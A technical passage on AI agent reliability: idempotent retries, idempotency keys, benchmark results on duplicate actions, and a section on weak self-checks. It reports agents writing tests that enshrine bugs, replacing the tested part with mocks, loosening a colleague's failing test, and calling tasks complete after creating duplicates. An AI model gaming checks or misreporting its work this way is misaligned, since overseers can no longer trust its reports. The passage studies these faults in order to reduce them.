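A migration script changes the structure or contents of a database. If the script raises every price by 10%, a product that cost €100 costs €110 after the first run and €121 after the second. A script that adds a column usually does less harm when run twice, since the column already exists and the second run stops with an error. But the agent may misread that error as a sign that the first run failed. Many migration tools keep a table of the scripts they have run, so the agent can check that table and look for the new column instead of running the script again.

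A test that uses the shop's real mail service sends an email every time it runs, so running it three times to confirm a fix sends the customer three order confirmations. Before rerunning it, the agent should check what the test affects and replace the mail service with a stand-in that only records messages. For payments, Stripe's *API v2 overview* describes sandboxes, isolated environments where developers can test requests.

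A check should only read. If the agent can't learn anything without acting, it should act on a test copy.

### Operations that are safe to repeat

According to AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, it is fairly simple to perform an action at most once, by sending a single request, or at least once, by resending the request until a reply arrives. Performing it exactly once is harder, and the usual solution is to make repeated requests harmless.

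An operation f is idempotent if running it twice leaves the same state as running it once:

f(f(x)) = f(x).

Setting a product's stock to 11 is idempotent, but subtracting one from it isn't. In HTTP, PUT and DELETE requests are idempotent by definition, while POST requests, which services often use to create records or charge cards, aren't. Only the effect has to be the same, not the response, so a second DELETE may return "not found" even though the first one worked.

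Idempotence doesn't protect against requests that arrive in the wrong order. Suppose the agent sets a customer's address, gets a timeout and sets it again. The customer then corrects the house number herself. If the agent's first request is still in progress, it can take effect after her correction and restore the wrong number.

A conditional write, mentioned earlier as a safeguard against a wrong verdict, prevents this. Suppose the shop has 12 units of a product and sells one:

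1. The agent reads the record, which shows 12 units and version 7.
2. It sends "set the stock to 11 if the version is still 7", and the request times out.
3. It sends exactly the same request again.

If the first request got lost, the second takes effect. If the first one worked, the record is at version 8 and the service refuses the second. If the first is still in progress, the second takes effect and raises the version to 8, so the service then refuses the first. In every case, the agent's requests together reduce the stock by one unit.

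A refusal can also mean that somebody else changed the record. The condition should name a version of the record where possible, because an ordinary field can return to an earlier value. For example, if a colleague reopens a ticket after the first attempt closed it, retrying "Close the ticket if it is open" could close it again.

Charging a card, sending an email and publishing a post all create something new, so the agent often has no earlier version to compare. These actions need an idempotency key.

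### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a request so that the service carries it out at most once. It works like this:

1. Before the first attempt, the client generates a unique key for the operation and saves it.
2. The client sends the request with the key attached.
3. The service looks up the key. If the key is new, the service carries out the request and stores the reply under it.
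4. If the client gets no reply, it sends the same request with the same key.
5. If the service has already finished the first request, it returns the stored reply without acting again. If the first request never arrived, it treats the second as new.

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes a further safeguard, in which the service compares a repeated request with the original and returns an error if they differ. This prevents an agent from accidentally charging €80 with the key it used for a €60 charge. If the original request is still running, the agent may get a "409 Conflict" error. It should then wait and retry with the same key, since a new key could start a second charge.

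Keys expire, and after that the same key can start a new operation. Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours in version 1 of its interface, and in version 2 a repeat counts as the same operation for 30 days. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a limit of 30 minutes, and Nuvei's *Idempotency support* gives 15 minutes. An agent that resumes an unfinished charge the next morning therefore needs to know how long the service keeps its keys. After a key expires, Stripe advises against retrying with either the old key or a new one until the client has found out what happened to the original request.

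A stored reply can also be an error. If the first request returned a 500 error, version 1 of Stripe's API returns the same error to every retry with that key. Retrying with the same key therefore won't show whether the customer was charged, and retrying with a new key could charge them again. The agent has to look for the charge, which is much easier if the original request included the shop's order number. Version 2 avoids most of this problem by running a failed request again when the agent retries it with the same key.

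Reusing a key for a new operation causes the opposite error. If the customer orders the same €60 product again and the agent uses the old key, the agent gets the old success message but the customer isn't charged for the new order. Stripe marks such replies with the header `Idempotent-Replayed: true`, so the harness should pass that header on to the model.

Keeping the key the same is the difficult part for an agent. Payment libraries often generate keys automatically and reuse them for their own retries, but Stripe says that an application has to save its own key if it retries through a separate call or after a restart. A model that calls its payment tool again makes a separate call. AWS describes the same problem in workflows that restart after a crash, where a key generated outside a saved step changes when the workflow runs again. The harness can avoid this by building the key from details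 of the task, such as the order number and the word "charge". A key built from the exact text of the request is less reliable because a model may phrase the request differently the second time.

The harness can avoid some repeated actions without the service's help. AWS suggests keeping a store of completed operations and checking it before acting, which stops a second session from repeating work whose result the first one recorded. But after a timeout the harness has no result to record, so it can't tell from the store whether the charge went through.

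### How often agents act twice

Li, whose simulated services came up earlier with stale reads, built the LIMBO benchmark to test whether avoiding duplicate actions depends on the model, the harness or the service. LIMBO has six services: social media, billing, work tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Its twelve kinds of task include billing several customers for an invoice and announcing a new release. The longest takes about ten writes.

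The benchmark produces twelve kinds of fault. In four of them a request times out: the service never carries it out, carries it out but loses the reply, carries it out after 90 seconds, or carries it out after a variable delay. In two others the service returns a "500" error, having carried out the request in one case but not in the other. One fault interrupts a batch halfway, and one delivers a request twice. The remaining four are clear failures, such as a service that is down. Li tested nine models in 25,930 runs, using a minimal harness and three harnesses in real use.

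In every task, the agent is told to perform each action exactly once. The agent can wait on a simulated clock or escalate to a simulated human operator, who finds out what happened and answers after 15 simulated minutes. A program counts the effects in a ledger, including double charges that the agent later refunds.

The table gives the share of runs in the minimal harness that had a duplicate. "Visible faults" are lost replies, misleading "500" errors and interrupted batches. In all three, an immediate read-back can show what happened.

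| Model | Visible faults | 90-second late commit | Redelivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 (87% of runs completed) | 83% | 84% | 85% |

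Li counts the first six as frontier models. When only the reply was lost, these six models created duplicates in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always looked before sending again. Their duplicate rate was 8% for a misleading "500", 56% for late commits and 74% for redelivery. GPT-5.4 mini and MAI-Code created duplicates in 18% of runs with a lost reply and 47% with a misleading "500".

The redelivery figures are almost the same for eight of the models because an agent can't react to a fault it doesn't see. These figures mostly reflect how many of the benchmark's writes were unprotected, so they don't predict how often redelivery causes duplicates elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra did best on late commits, but its 95% interval (13% to 42%) overlaps with GPT-6 Sol's.

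Originally, only the billing service and one social platform accepted keys. Li then changed the services so that every write that wasn't already idempotent accepted one, and reran four of the models. The duplicate rate across all runs with a fault fell from 28% to 4%.

| Fault | Original services | Every write accepts a key |
|---|---|---|
| Lost reply | 9% | 4% |
| Misleading "500" | 21% | 6% |
| Interrupted batch | 25% | 0% |
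| 90-second late commit | 61% | 9% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 7% |

The agents attached keys in 98% of these runs without a special harness. Li added this comparison after planning the main experiment and calls it exploratory, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

Keys prevented duplicates only when the agent reused the same key for the retry. In late-commit runs, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key created a duplicate. Of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key, 68% created one. Two agents made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both created duplicates. According to Li, IdempotencyBench, a 2026 benchmark by Sanjana Gopnal Swamy that uses scripted agents instead of models, had already shown that keys prevent duplicates only if they stay the same across retries.

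The harness made little difference by itself. The three real harnesses produced duplicates in 27% to 30% of runs, and the minimal one in 26%. Mansoor and colleagues' wrapper, which checks before it retries, changed the four models' success rates by at most three percentage points. This fits the earlier suspicion that strong models gain little from the wrapper because they already check.

Many client libraries automatically resend a request after a timeout without notifying the program that called them. When Li added this behaviour, the share of runs that did everything exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the library had created the duplicate before any result reached the model.

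A more careful layer also backfired in one case. The layer told the model that it would check before any identical retry. GPT-6 Sol then relied on that check, which couldn't detect a request still in progress. The model escalated in 3% of late-commit runs instead of 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%.

The agents weren't noticeably more careful with writes that couldn't be undone. After an unclear reply, they repeated irreversible writes, such as emails, without checking in 9.6% of runs and reversible ones in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

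### Why having no way to check led to fewer duplicates

Frontier models created duplicates in 28% of runs when they could read a write back from an up-to-date source and 31% when the source lagged. When they couldn't read it back at all, the rate was only 13%. (These figures cover visible faults and late commits.)

The agents escalated to the operator, who could tell them what had happened, in 87% of runs where they had no way to check. When they had a read path, they usually checked for themselves and trusted the answer, even though it couldn't include a request still in progress.

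The 13% figure rests on just one social platform, the only one in LIMBO with no way to list its posts. The simulated operator is also unusually helpful, because he always tells the truth. He takes 15 minutes to reply, and by then a commit that was 90 seconds late has already landed, so some of the benefit may come from the wait. In a separate test where he never answered, the overall duplicate rate didn't rise (26%, compared with 28% with an operator), so the lack of a reply didn't lead the agents to resend blindly.

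Frontier models do so well after a lost reply because they have a read path. But it is a mistake to treat an empty read as proof that the action won't take effect.

### Why a read-back can't settle a late commit

In one run of the LIMBO benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on LinkedIn. The timeline shows what it did, but only the 90-second figure comes from the benchmark. The other times are invented.

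| Time | Event | Posts on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent sends the post | 0 |
| 30 s | The request times out | 0 |
| 35 s | The agent lists recent posts and doesn't find it | 0 |
| 40 s | The agent sends the post again and gets a success message | 1 |
| 45 s | The agent lists recent posts again and finds one | 1 |
| 60 s | The agent reports that the task is complete | 1 |
| 90 s | The first request takes effect | 2 |

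Both read-backs were accurate. GPT-6 Astra, given the same task and fault, escalated instead of sending the post again, and the announcement appeared once.

Li proves that no agent can solve this by reading alone. Take a write that isn't idempotent and accepts no key. It times out at t₀, and reads show new effects after a visibility lag of λ. Compare two worlds:

- In the first, the request got lost and never takes effect.
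- In the second, it takes effect at t₀ + δ.

An agent that always completes the task within time T in the first world always creates a duplicate in the second world for every δ > T + λ (Proposition 1).

The proof starts with the first world, where the agent can complete the task only by sending the request again, so it must do so by t₀ + T. In the second world, the original request hasn't become visible by then, so every read has returned the same result as in the first. An agent whose decisions depend only on what it observes must therefore send the request again there too, and the original then takes effect as well. In the timeline, t₀ is 30 seconds, δ is 60 and λ is zero. The agent sent the post again 10 seconds after the timeout, when the first request still had 50 seconds to go.

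An agent without a key therefore has to either resend the request, and risk acting twice if the first one was only slow, or never resend it, and risk leaving the task undone if the first one was lost. The first risk remains however long it waits before resending. A better model can't avoid this choice, but it can choose more sensibly for each action. For example, a missed social media post is easy to fix the next day, while an email can't be recalled.

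Under Proposition 2, an agent produces exactly one effect if it resends a request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement. This holds if the service carries out the request for each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped.

Retrying with the same key makes the request take effect exactly once. Every copy has that key, including the original that is still in progress and any copy the network delivers twice, so at most one can take effect. The agent keeps sending until it receives an acknowledgement, so at least one does.

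Real services don't always meet the proof's conditions. The proof assumes that keys never expire, but a service that keeps them for 15 minutes protects retries only for that long. It also assumes that retrying eventually produces an acknowledgement, which won't happen if the service has stored a "500" error under the key.

### Waiting for a late commit

Proposition 1 leaves one option. If the service guarantees that every request either takes effect within Δ seconds of being sent or never does, the agent can wait Δ + λ seconds after sending the request and read once. If that read doesn't show the effect, the request will never take effect.

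In LIMBO, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending after a late commit still created a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using read paths with a documented lag, and they waited out that lag from the moment of the error. This was too short because the lag starts only when the action takes effect. Suppose an email request times out after 30 seconds, the email goes out at 90 seconds, and the "Sent" folder lags by 120 seconds. An agent that waits 120 seconds after the timeout reads the folder at 150 seconds, but the email doesn't appear there until 210, so the agent finds nothing and sends a second one.

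Li tested harness policies that wait a set time, plus the documented lag, before checking and allowing a retry. One set of runs had the fixed 90-second delay, and the other had delays between 40 seconds and two hours, mostly towards the shorter end. The table gives the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once and the average simulated length of a run.

| Policy | Fixed delay | Length | Variable delay | Length |
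|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides | 39% | 2.9 min | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 60 seconds | 43% | 3.2 min | 42% | 2.9 min |
| Wait 120 seconds | 99% | 3.8 min | Not tested | |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 min | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 15 minutes | Not tested | | 71% | 14.3 min |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Wait exactly as long as necessary | 100% | 2.3 min | 99% | 19.5 min |
| Every write accepts a key | 91% | 0.9 min | 92% | 0.9 min |

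When the delay was fixed, waiting two minutes worked better than using keys, because the agents sometimes left the key off their first attempt. Waiting also added less than a minute to the average run, so it is a good remedy when the service guarantees a short limit on the delay.

Without such a guarantee, waiting is slow and still fails. Even an hour's wait was long enough for only 82% of the variable delays. Waiting exactly as long as necessary took about 20 times as long as using keys, and a real agent can't do it because it would have to know in advance when the request will land. The percentages depend on the delays Li chose, but any finite wait fails if some requests take longer.

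Few services document a maximum processing time, according to Li. The client's own timeout can't stand in for one, because it limits only how long the client waits for a response.

### How the wording of instructions and tools changes retries

Models duplicate fewer actions when the task asks for each action to happen exactly once, or when the tool descriptions mention lag. Either addition takes only a few tokens. When Li removed the exactly-once sentence, the duplicate rate for visible faults rose from 12% to 22% across six models. Most of the rise came from the weaker models, whose rate went from 29% to 51%. In another set of runs, removing every statement about lag from the tool descriptions raised duplicates from 22% to 34%.

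Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, looked at a single decision after a timeout. Their benchmark asks whether the evidence justified a retry, even if the retry happened to do no harm. Let a be the proposed retry, o what the agent has observed, c what the service guarantees, and W(o, c) every situation consistent with both. A retry is justified if

ProtectedReplay(a, c) ∨ ∀w ∈ W(o, c): Terminal(w) ∧ EffectFree(w).

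An agent can safely retry an uncertain action if the retry uses the same idempotency key as the original request, or if it is certain that the original request ended without an effect. A read that finds no effect doesn't establish this certainty unless the service guarantees that such a result also rules out requests still in progress.

In their main experiment, the researchers gave the model the original key and told it that this key was still valid and that a different key offered no protection. Some prompts also included a second, useless key, and the researchers varied only its description. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna made 40 decisions for each wording.

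| Description of the useless key | Retried with the right key | Retried with the useless key | Left the matter unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key shown | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |

The result held with three new phrasings of each kind. Luna used the right key in 113 of 120 decisions with neutral descriptions and in 27 of 120 with descriptions that mentioned recovery. The label "recovery key" suggests that the key is meant for this purpose, so Luna was misled by the label's meaning, not by a trivial change in formatting. The explicit "not a recommendation" wording prevented wrong retries but also made Luna give up on many safe ones, which a benchmark that counted only duplicates would have missed.

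Not every model showed this weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra used the right key all 40 times with each of the four original wordings. The experiment covered only four software tasks, with the models' reasoning turned off. In a second experiment, with no key available, Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list of options, and Liu and colleagues don't know why.

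One cautious decision doesn't guarantee a safe run. In a related test, GPT-5.6 Sol left the matter unresolved in all 128 decisions, but it created duplicates in 65% of LIMBO's late-commit runs, where it could keep acting. The two tests used different tasks and settings, so their results aren't directly comparable.

The simplest precaution is to have the harness attach the idempotency key and reuse it for every retry of the same operation, so the model can't pick the wrong key or invent a new one.

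### What to do after an unclear reply

Before the first attempt, the harness should save the key, the exact request and the time outside the model's context. The request should also contain something the agent can search for later, such as the order number. If the reply then leaves the outcome open, the agent and its harness can work through these steps:

1. **Use the same key.** If the first request had a key and the service still keeps it, send the identical request with that key, and lengthen the wait between attempts. If the first request had no key, adding one now doesn't help, because the service can't connect the two. If the service returns a stored server error or the key has expired, go to step 3.

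2. **Repeat a harmless operation.** If the write is conditional, send it again with the original condition. If it is idempotent, send it again unless somebody may have changed the record since.

3. **Read back.** Look for the effect by the most reliable path. If it is there, the verdict is true and the agent shouldn't send anything. For a batch, note which items are missing.

4. **Wait for a known limit.** If the effect isn't there, and the service guarantees both a maximum processing time and a maximum lag, wait for the sum of the two, counted from the last attempt. Then read again, and resend only what is still missing.

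5. **Escalate.** If there is no such guarantee, the verdict is unknown and the agent shouldn't resend. It should hand the matter to someone who can look inside the service, and tell them what it sent, when, under which key, and what it has found since.

For the €60 charge, step 1 is usually enough. If the service accepts keys and the harness attached one, the agent can send the charge again without first finding out what happened. If the service doesn't accept keys and guarantees no time limit, the agent should look for the charge and, if it isn't there, ask the payment company before charging the card again.

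## Checks that pass when the work is wrong

A check can mislead an agent even when every request arrives on time and every copy is up to date. An agent that misunderstood the task may check its work with the same misunderstanding. The result is a self-confirming check, which passes even when the work is wrong because it relies on the same assumption as the work. One example is the read-back that reused the wrong customer's identifier. Waiting and reading again doesn't help, because the agent repeats the same mistake.

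### Six weak checks

Suppose the shop's owner asks a coding agent to make shipping free on orders of €50 or more. Until now, every order has cost €4.90 to ship. The agent's new code drops the fee only if `total > 50`, so an order of exactly €50 still costs €4.90 to ship. All the checks in this table would miss the error.

| Weak check | What the agent does | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Testing what the code does, not what the owner asked for | Runs the code on a €50 order, gets €4.90, and writes a test with €4.90 as the right answer | The expected value came from the faulty code |
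| Computing the expected value with the same faulty logic | Writes a test that works out the fee with its own `total > 50` | The test and the code make the same mistake |
| Replacing the failing part with a mock | Tests the checkout page with a stand-in that always returns a fee of 0 | The test never runs the real calculation |
| Checking only that a file exists | Generates a new page of shipping prices and confirms that the file is there | A page with the wrong prices is also a file |
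| Printing a value and judging it by eye | Prints the fees for orders of €20, €50 and €80, sees 4.90, 4.90 and 0, and moves on | The numbers match what the agent had in mind |
| Loosening a failing test | Changes the order in a colleague's test from €50 to €51 after the test fails | The test no longer covers the faulty case |

The printing command also returns 0 whatever it prints, so it gives no warning if a later edit breaks the fee. Changing a test is sometimes right, since the test may be out of date, but the agent needs a reason from the request, not just a failed test.

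Language models can easily end up testing what code does instead of what it should do, because they are given the code but often not the intended behaviour. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a Java method that compares two pieces of text. The method should treat "abc" as equal to "abc" even if the two are stored in different types of object. The buggy version returns false in that case, and a model that saw this version wrote a test requiring false.

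The researchers asked eleven models to write tests for 318 Java methods with real bugs, then ran each test on the buggy and the fixed version. When the models were given the buggy code, 3.84% of their tests treated the bug as correct behavior and 2.98% exposed it. When they were given the fixed code, 0.46% treated the bug as correct and 8.51% exposed it. Most tests did neither. About 94% of the tests that passed on the buggy code also passed on the fixed code, so they were correct but didn't check the buggy behavior.

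The 2025 models that, when given fixed code, wrote the most tests that catch the bug also wrote the most tests that assert the buggy behavior when given buggy code (r = 0.90). A better grasp of the code may make this mistake more likely. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) describes an earlier case, in which a model rejected a test's expected value because the method "is expected to return -2", a number it had taken from the implementation.

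Test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, doesn't reveal the problem either. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that a test with a wrong expected value passes on the faulty code and also covers it. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) warns that coverage measured on buggy code may not indicate whether the tests will detect the bug.

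Mocks, such as the stand-in for the mail service mentioned earlier, are often useful. They cause problems when they replace the part that the agent is supposed to test, or return something the real part never would. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) analysed over 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 and found that coding agents were more likely than other contributors to add mocks to tests. The study didn't assess how many of those mocks were harmful. One remedy is to build the mock from recordings of the real part, which requires a real part that runs. Some older tools described in *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) do this.

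### How ten terminal agents checked their own work

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how often an agent's own checks give the right answer. They ran ten models on TerminalBench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, three times each. All ten used the same harness, Terminus-2, whose basic prompt doesn't tell the model to check its work. The researchers then analysed each trajectory as follows:

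1. Three models acted as judges, including GLM-5.2, which was also one of the ten tested. They marked the point at which the agent first had a complete solution that it could have submitted.
2. The judges recorded whether the agent then checked that solution, and whether its first round of checks showed an error, showed none or gave no usable result.
3. The researchers replayed the agent's commands in a fresh environment up to the marked point, and ran the benchmark's grading program on the result.
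4. They compared that grade with the outcome of the agent's checks and with the grade of its final solution.

In one task, the agent had to complete a formal proof that n + m = m + n. It wrote a full proof and ran the proof checker, which reported an error. The replay confirmed that the proof was wrong. The agent corrected it, and the final version passed, so the run counts as a detected error and a successful repair.

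| Metric | What it measures | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification trigger rate | Complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.53% | 98–100% |
| Verification outcome rate | Checks that gave a usable result | 99.36% | 99–100% |
| Error detection rate | Wrong solutions in which the checks showed an error | 61.43% | 49–72% |
| Error-signal precision | Solutions with an apparent error that really were wrong | 92.65% | 85–99% |
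| Correct pass rate | Correct solutions that passed | 90.25% | 87–93% |
| Verification pass reliability | Solutions that passed and really were correct | 51.52% | 30–67% |
| Repair success rate | Detected errors that the agent successfully repaired | 49.36% | 24–76% |

The agents nearly always checked their solutions, and the errors they found were usually real. But the checks missed almost four in ten wrong solutions, and only about half of the solutions that passed were correct. When a check did expose an error, the agents fixed it only about half the time.

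Stronger models didn't detect a larger share of their errors. GPT-5.5 detected 49.6%, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much weaker model, detected 71.5%. This is probably because a strong model makes fewer obvious errors, so those that remain are harder to find. GPT-5.5's repairs had a success rate of 75%, compared with 25% for Qwen's.

A "pass" in this study refers only to the first round of checks, and the agent may keep working afterwards. GPT-5.5's first solutions were correct in 49.2% of cases and its final solutions in 78.7%. Repairs of detected errors account for about 19 points of that rise (0.508 × 0.496 × 0.755). Most of the other 10 or so points probably came from wrong solutions that passed the first round but that the agent later corrected. The 51.52% figure therefore understates how often an agent's final solution is correct.

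The figures also depend on the judges' labels. On 20 trajectories whose labels people had reviewed, the three judges got every label right in 77% to 87% of cases. In the full set, all three marked exactly the same starting point in 74% of trajectories, and the researchers settled most of the rest by majority vote. The labelling rules count even a bare check that a file exists as a pass, so the results average over good and poor checks, and a well-designed test should help more than that average. The rules also count an error as detected if the output clearly shows it, even if the agent overlooks it, so the agents may have noticed fewer than 61% of their errors.

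The study used only one harness, and another might change how often and how well agents check. GPT-5.5 and the other leading models in the study also have successors by now.

### What a pass is worth

These rates make it possible to calculate how much more confident an agent should be after a pass. Let p be the probability that the solution was correct before the check, c the share of correct solutions that pass, and d the share of wrong solutions that the check detects. By Bayes' rule,

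P(correct | pass) = pc / (pc + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

The averages from the study are c = 0.9025 and d = 0.6143, and 32% of first solutions were correct. If the few checks without a usable result count as passes, then

P(correct | pass) = (0.32 × 0.9025) / (0.32 × 0.9025 + 0.68 × 0.3857) ≈ 0.52.

This is close to the measured 51.52%. For a task that the agent gets right 80% of the time, the same calculation gives 90%. The last column of the table shows the probability that work that passed would be correct if the check detected 90% of errors.

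| Chance of being correct before the check | After a pass, with 61% of errors detected | After a pass, with 90% of errors detected |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 52% | 81% |
| 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 80% | 90% | 97% |

These numbers are only illustrative, because they pool ten models and many kinds of task. With the average rates, a pass multiplies the odds that the solution is correct by c / (1 − d), or about 2.3. The factor is 3.1 for Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest model in the study, and 1.8 for GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.5's rates, a pass would raise an 80% chance of being correct to 88%, compared with 90% at the average rates.

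A second check helps only if it can catch errors the first one missed. If the two checks miss errors independently, the second raises the figure from 52% to 72%. The figure stays at 52% if the second check shares the first one's assumption, and even ten more tests containing the same `total > 50` wouldn't raise it.

### Making a check independent

The agent should write down what counts as success before it starts work, so that its results don't shape the standard. For the shipping fee, the standard could be that a €49.99 order has a €4.90 fee and a €50.00 order has none.

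The criterion should come from the request, here from the words "or more". Zhao, Zhou and Cohen tested a version of this idea by having a model describe what each buggy method was meant to do, then giving the test writer that description without the code. The share of tests that asserted the bug fell from 3.84% with the code alone to 2.69%, and the share that exposed it rose from 2.98% to 4.50%. When the test writer saw both the code and the description, the shares were 3.80% and 3.17%, hardly better than with the code alone.

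An agent that has just written the code can't remove it from its context, but the harness can start a new model call that contains only the request and the information needed to run the code. The gain might be larger than in the experiment, because the models there had to infer the intended behaviour from buggy code, while an agent has the request itself.

An agent can catch a test that never reaches the problem by checking whether it fails before the problem is fixed, as in the earlier bug fix. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) describes a generated test that covered only comparisons with an empty reference, which the buggy code already handled correctly.

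But a test can fail on the old code and pass on the new code even when the new code is wrong. A test with an €80 order fails on the shop's old code, which charged everyone for shipping, and passes on the faulty new code. The same paper describes a more serious case, in which the model builds the same misunderstanding into both its fix and its test. The test fails on the buggy program and passes on the model's fix, but it also fails on the developer's correct fix.

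*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these precautions. One agent writes a test from the bug report and the unfixed code, without seeing any attempt at a fix. The harness confirms that the test fails on the unfixed code, then freezes the test so that a second agent, which repairs the program, can't loosen it.

A test that the repair agent hadn't written helped it fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The agent's first attempt checked the type of an argument only if the argument wasn't empty, so an empty list got through. The separate test included an empty list, and the agent corrected the condition. If the agent had written the test itself, it might easily have left out the empty list there too.

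The researchers measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects. The table gives the share of bugs fixed, averaged over three runs.

| Source of the test | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B repairs | GPT-5.6 Sol repairs |
|---|---|---|
| No separate test | 61.2% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 57.3% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 85.7% |
| The benchmark's own hidden tests | 69.4% | 89.7% |

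Separation alone didn't help, because Qwen repaired fewer bugs with its own separate tests than with none. Only 22.2% of those tests both failed on the unfixed code and passed on the reference fix, compared with 87.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A wrong test that the repair agent can't change pushes it towards the wrong fix. Tao and colleagues let the agent submit a fix that fails the test if it believes the test is mistaken, but this wasn't enough to prevent the loss. (After training for both roles, Qwen reached 72.6%.)

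The gains with good tests also partly reflect extra computing, since the agents did more work writing tests and revising fixes. The gains were much smaller on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, where GPT-5.6 Sol's own tests raised its score only from 61.6% to 62.3%. The hidden tests raised it to 73.4%, so a much larger gain was possible. A typical bug in that benchmark has three hidden tests instead of one, and a test that covers one behaviour may leave the others unchecked.

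Another way to escape a shared assumption is to look for a counterexample. For the shipping fee, the agent would ask which order total could produce the wrong fee, which leads quickly to €50. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure called BlackSwan. Before an agent changes anything, it states the effect it expects and lists specific ways the action could be wrong. It then looks for evidence of each, using read-only actions. An agent splitting a dinner bill could confirm the amount and the guest list and still miss a message from a guest who had cancelled. Listing "somebody on the list didn't come" as a possible error would give it a reason to read the messages.

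They tested it on 417 difficult tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, and varied the two parts of the method separately. The table gives the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-27B completed with its reasoning mode off.

| Question | Possible problems written down before looking | Possible problems considered while looking |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true for this action to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

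Asking the agent how its action could be wrong made almost no difference unless it wrote down its answers before looking. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model that raises doubts while looking tends to choose ones it expects to dismiss. An agent without any of these checks completed 48.0% of the tasks.

BlackSwan checks actions before they run, so it gives only indirect evidence about checks made afterwards. The most similar case is its check on the action that ends the task, when most of the work is already done. BlackSwan flagged that action in 20.7% of the runs that failed and 2.9% of those that succeeded. ACCORD, an earlier method that looks for evidence in favour of an action, flagged it in 1.8% of failed runs and 4.1% of successful ones. The researchers had to rebuild ACCORD from its description, so the original might do better. In more than half of ACCORD's failures, none of its checks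 read anything from the app where the error was, compared with 11.3% for BlackSwan. On three of the four models in the study, however, BlackSwan cost between 1.5 and 9.4 times as much as an agent without checks.

The agent can also use evidence that it didn't produce. The proof checker in TerminalBench applied rules that the agent couldn't change, and the hidden tests in SWE-bench came from outside the run. The hidden tests raised Qwen's score by 8.2 points, twice as much as the tests that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote did. For the shipping fee, the agent could place a €50 order in a test copy of the shop and compare the receipt with the shop's published terms.

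### Whether a second model makes the same mistakes

A second model can also provide evidence, and it is easy to add. It would be most useful if its errors were independent of the first model's, meaning that

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails).

If two programs each fail 10 of 100 tests and their failures are independent, they should fail one test in common on average. In practice, they share many more failures.

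*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same program for a missile-defence system, and their programs often failed on the same inputs. In the new experiment, coding agents wrote the program, using 23 models and three programming languages. The researchers then ran a million random inputs through the 48 programs that had passed an initial screening. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their errors were independent.

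Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. They had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and among agents from different companies.

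Having three programs vote on each answer still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of the original total, and any two programs that answer correctly can outvote it. Voting can't remove an error that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found a similar pattern in twelve models' solutions to 224 programming problems (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, and the figure fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

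Voting can even be less accurate than using a single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

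*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, so a second model from another developer is the better choice. Errors also overlap more between more accurate models, so two strong models may agree on a wrong answer more often than their individual scores suggest.

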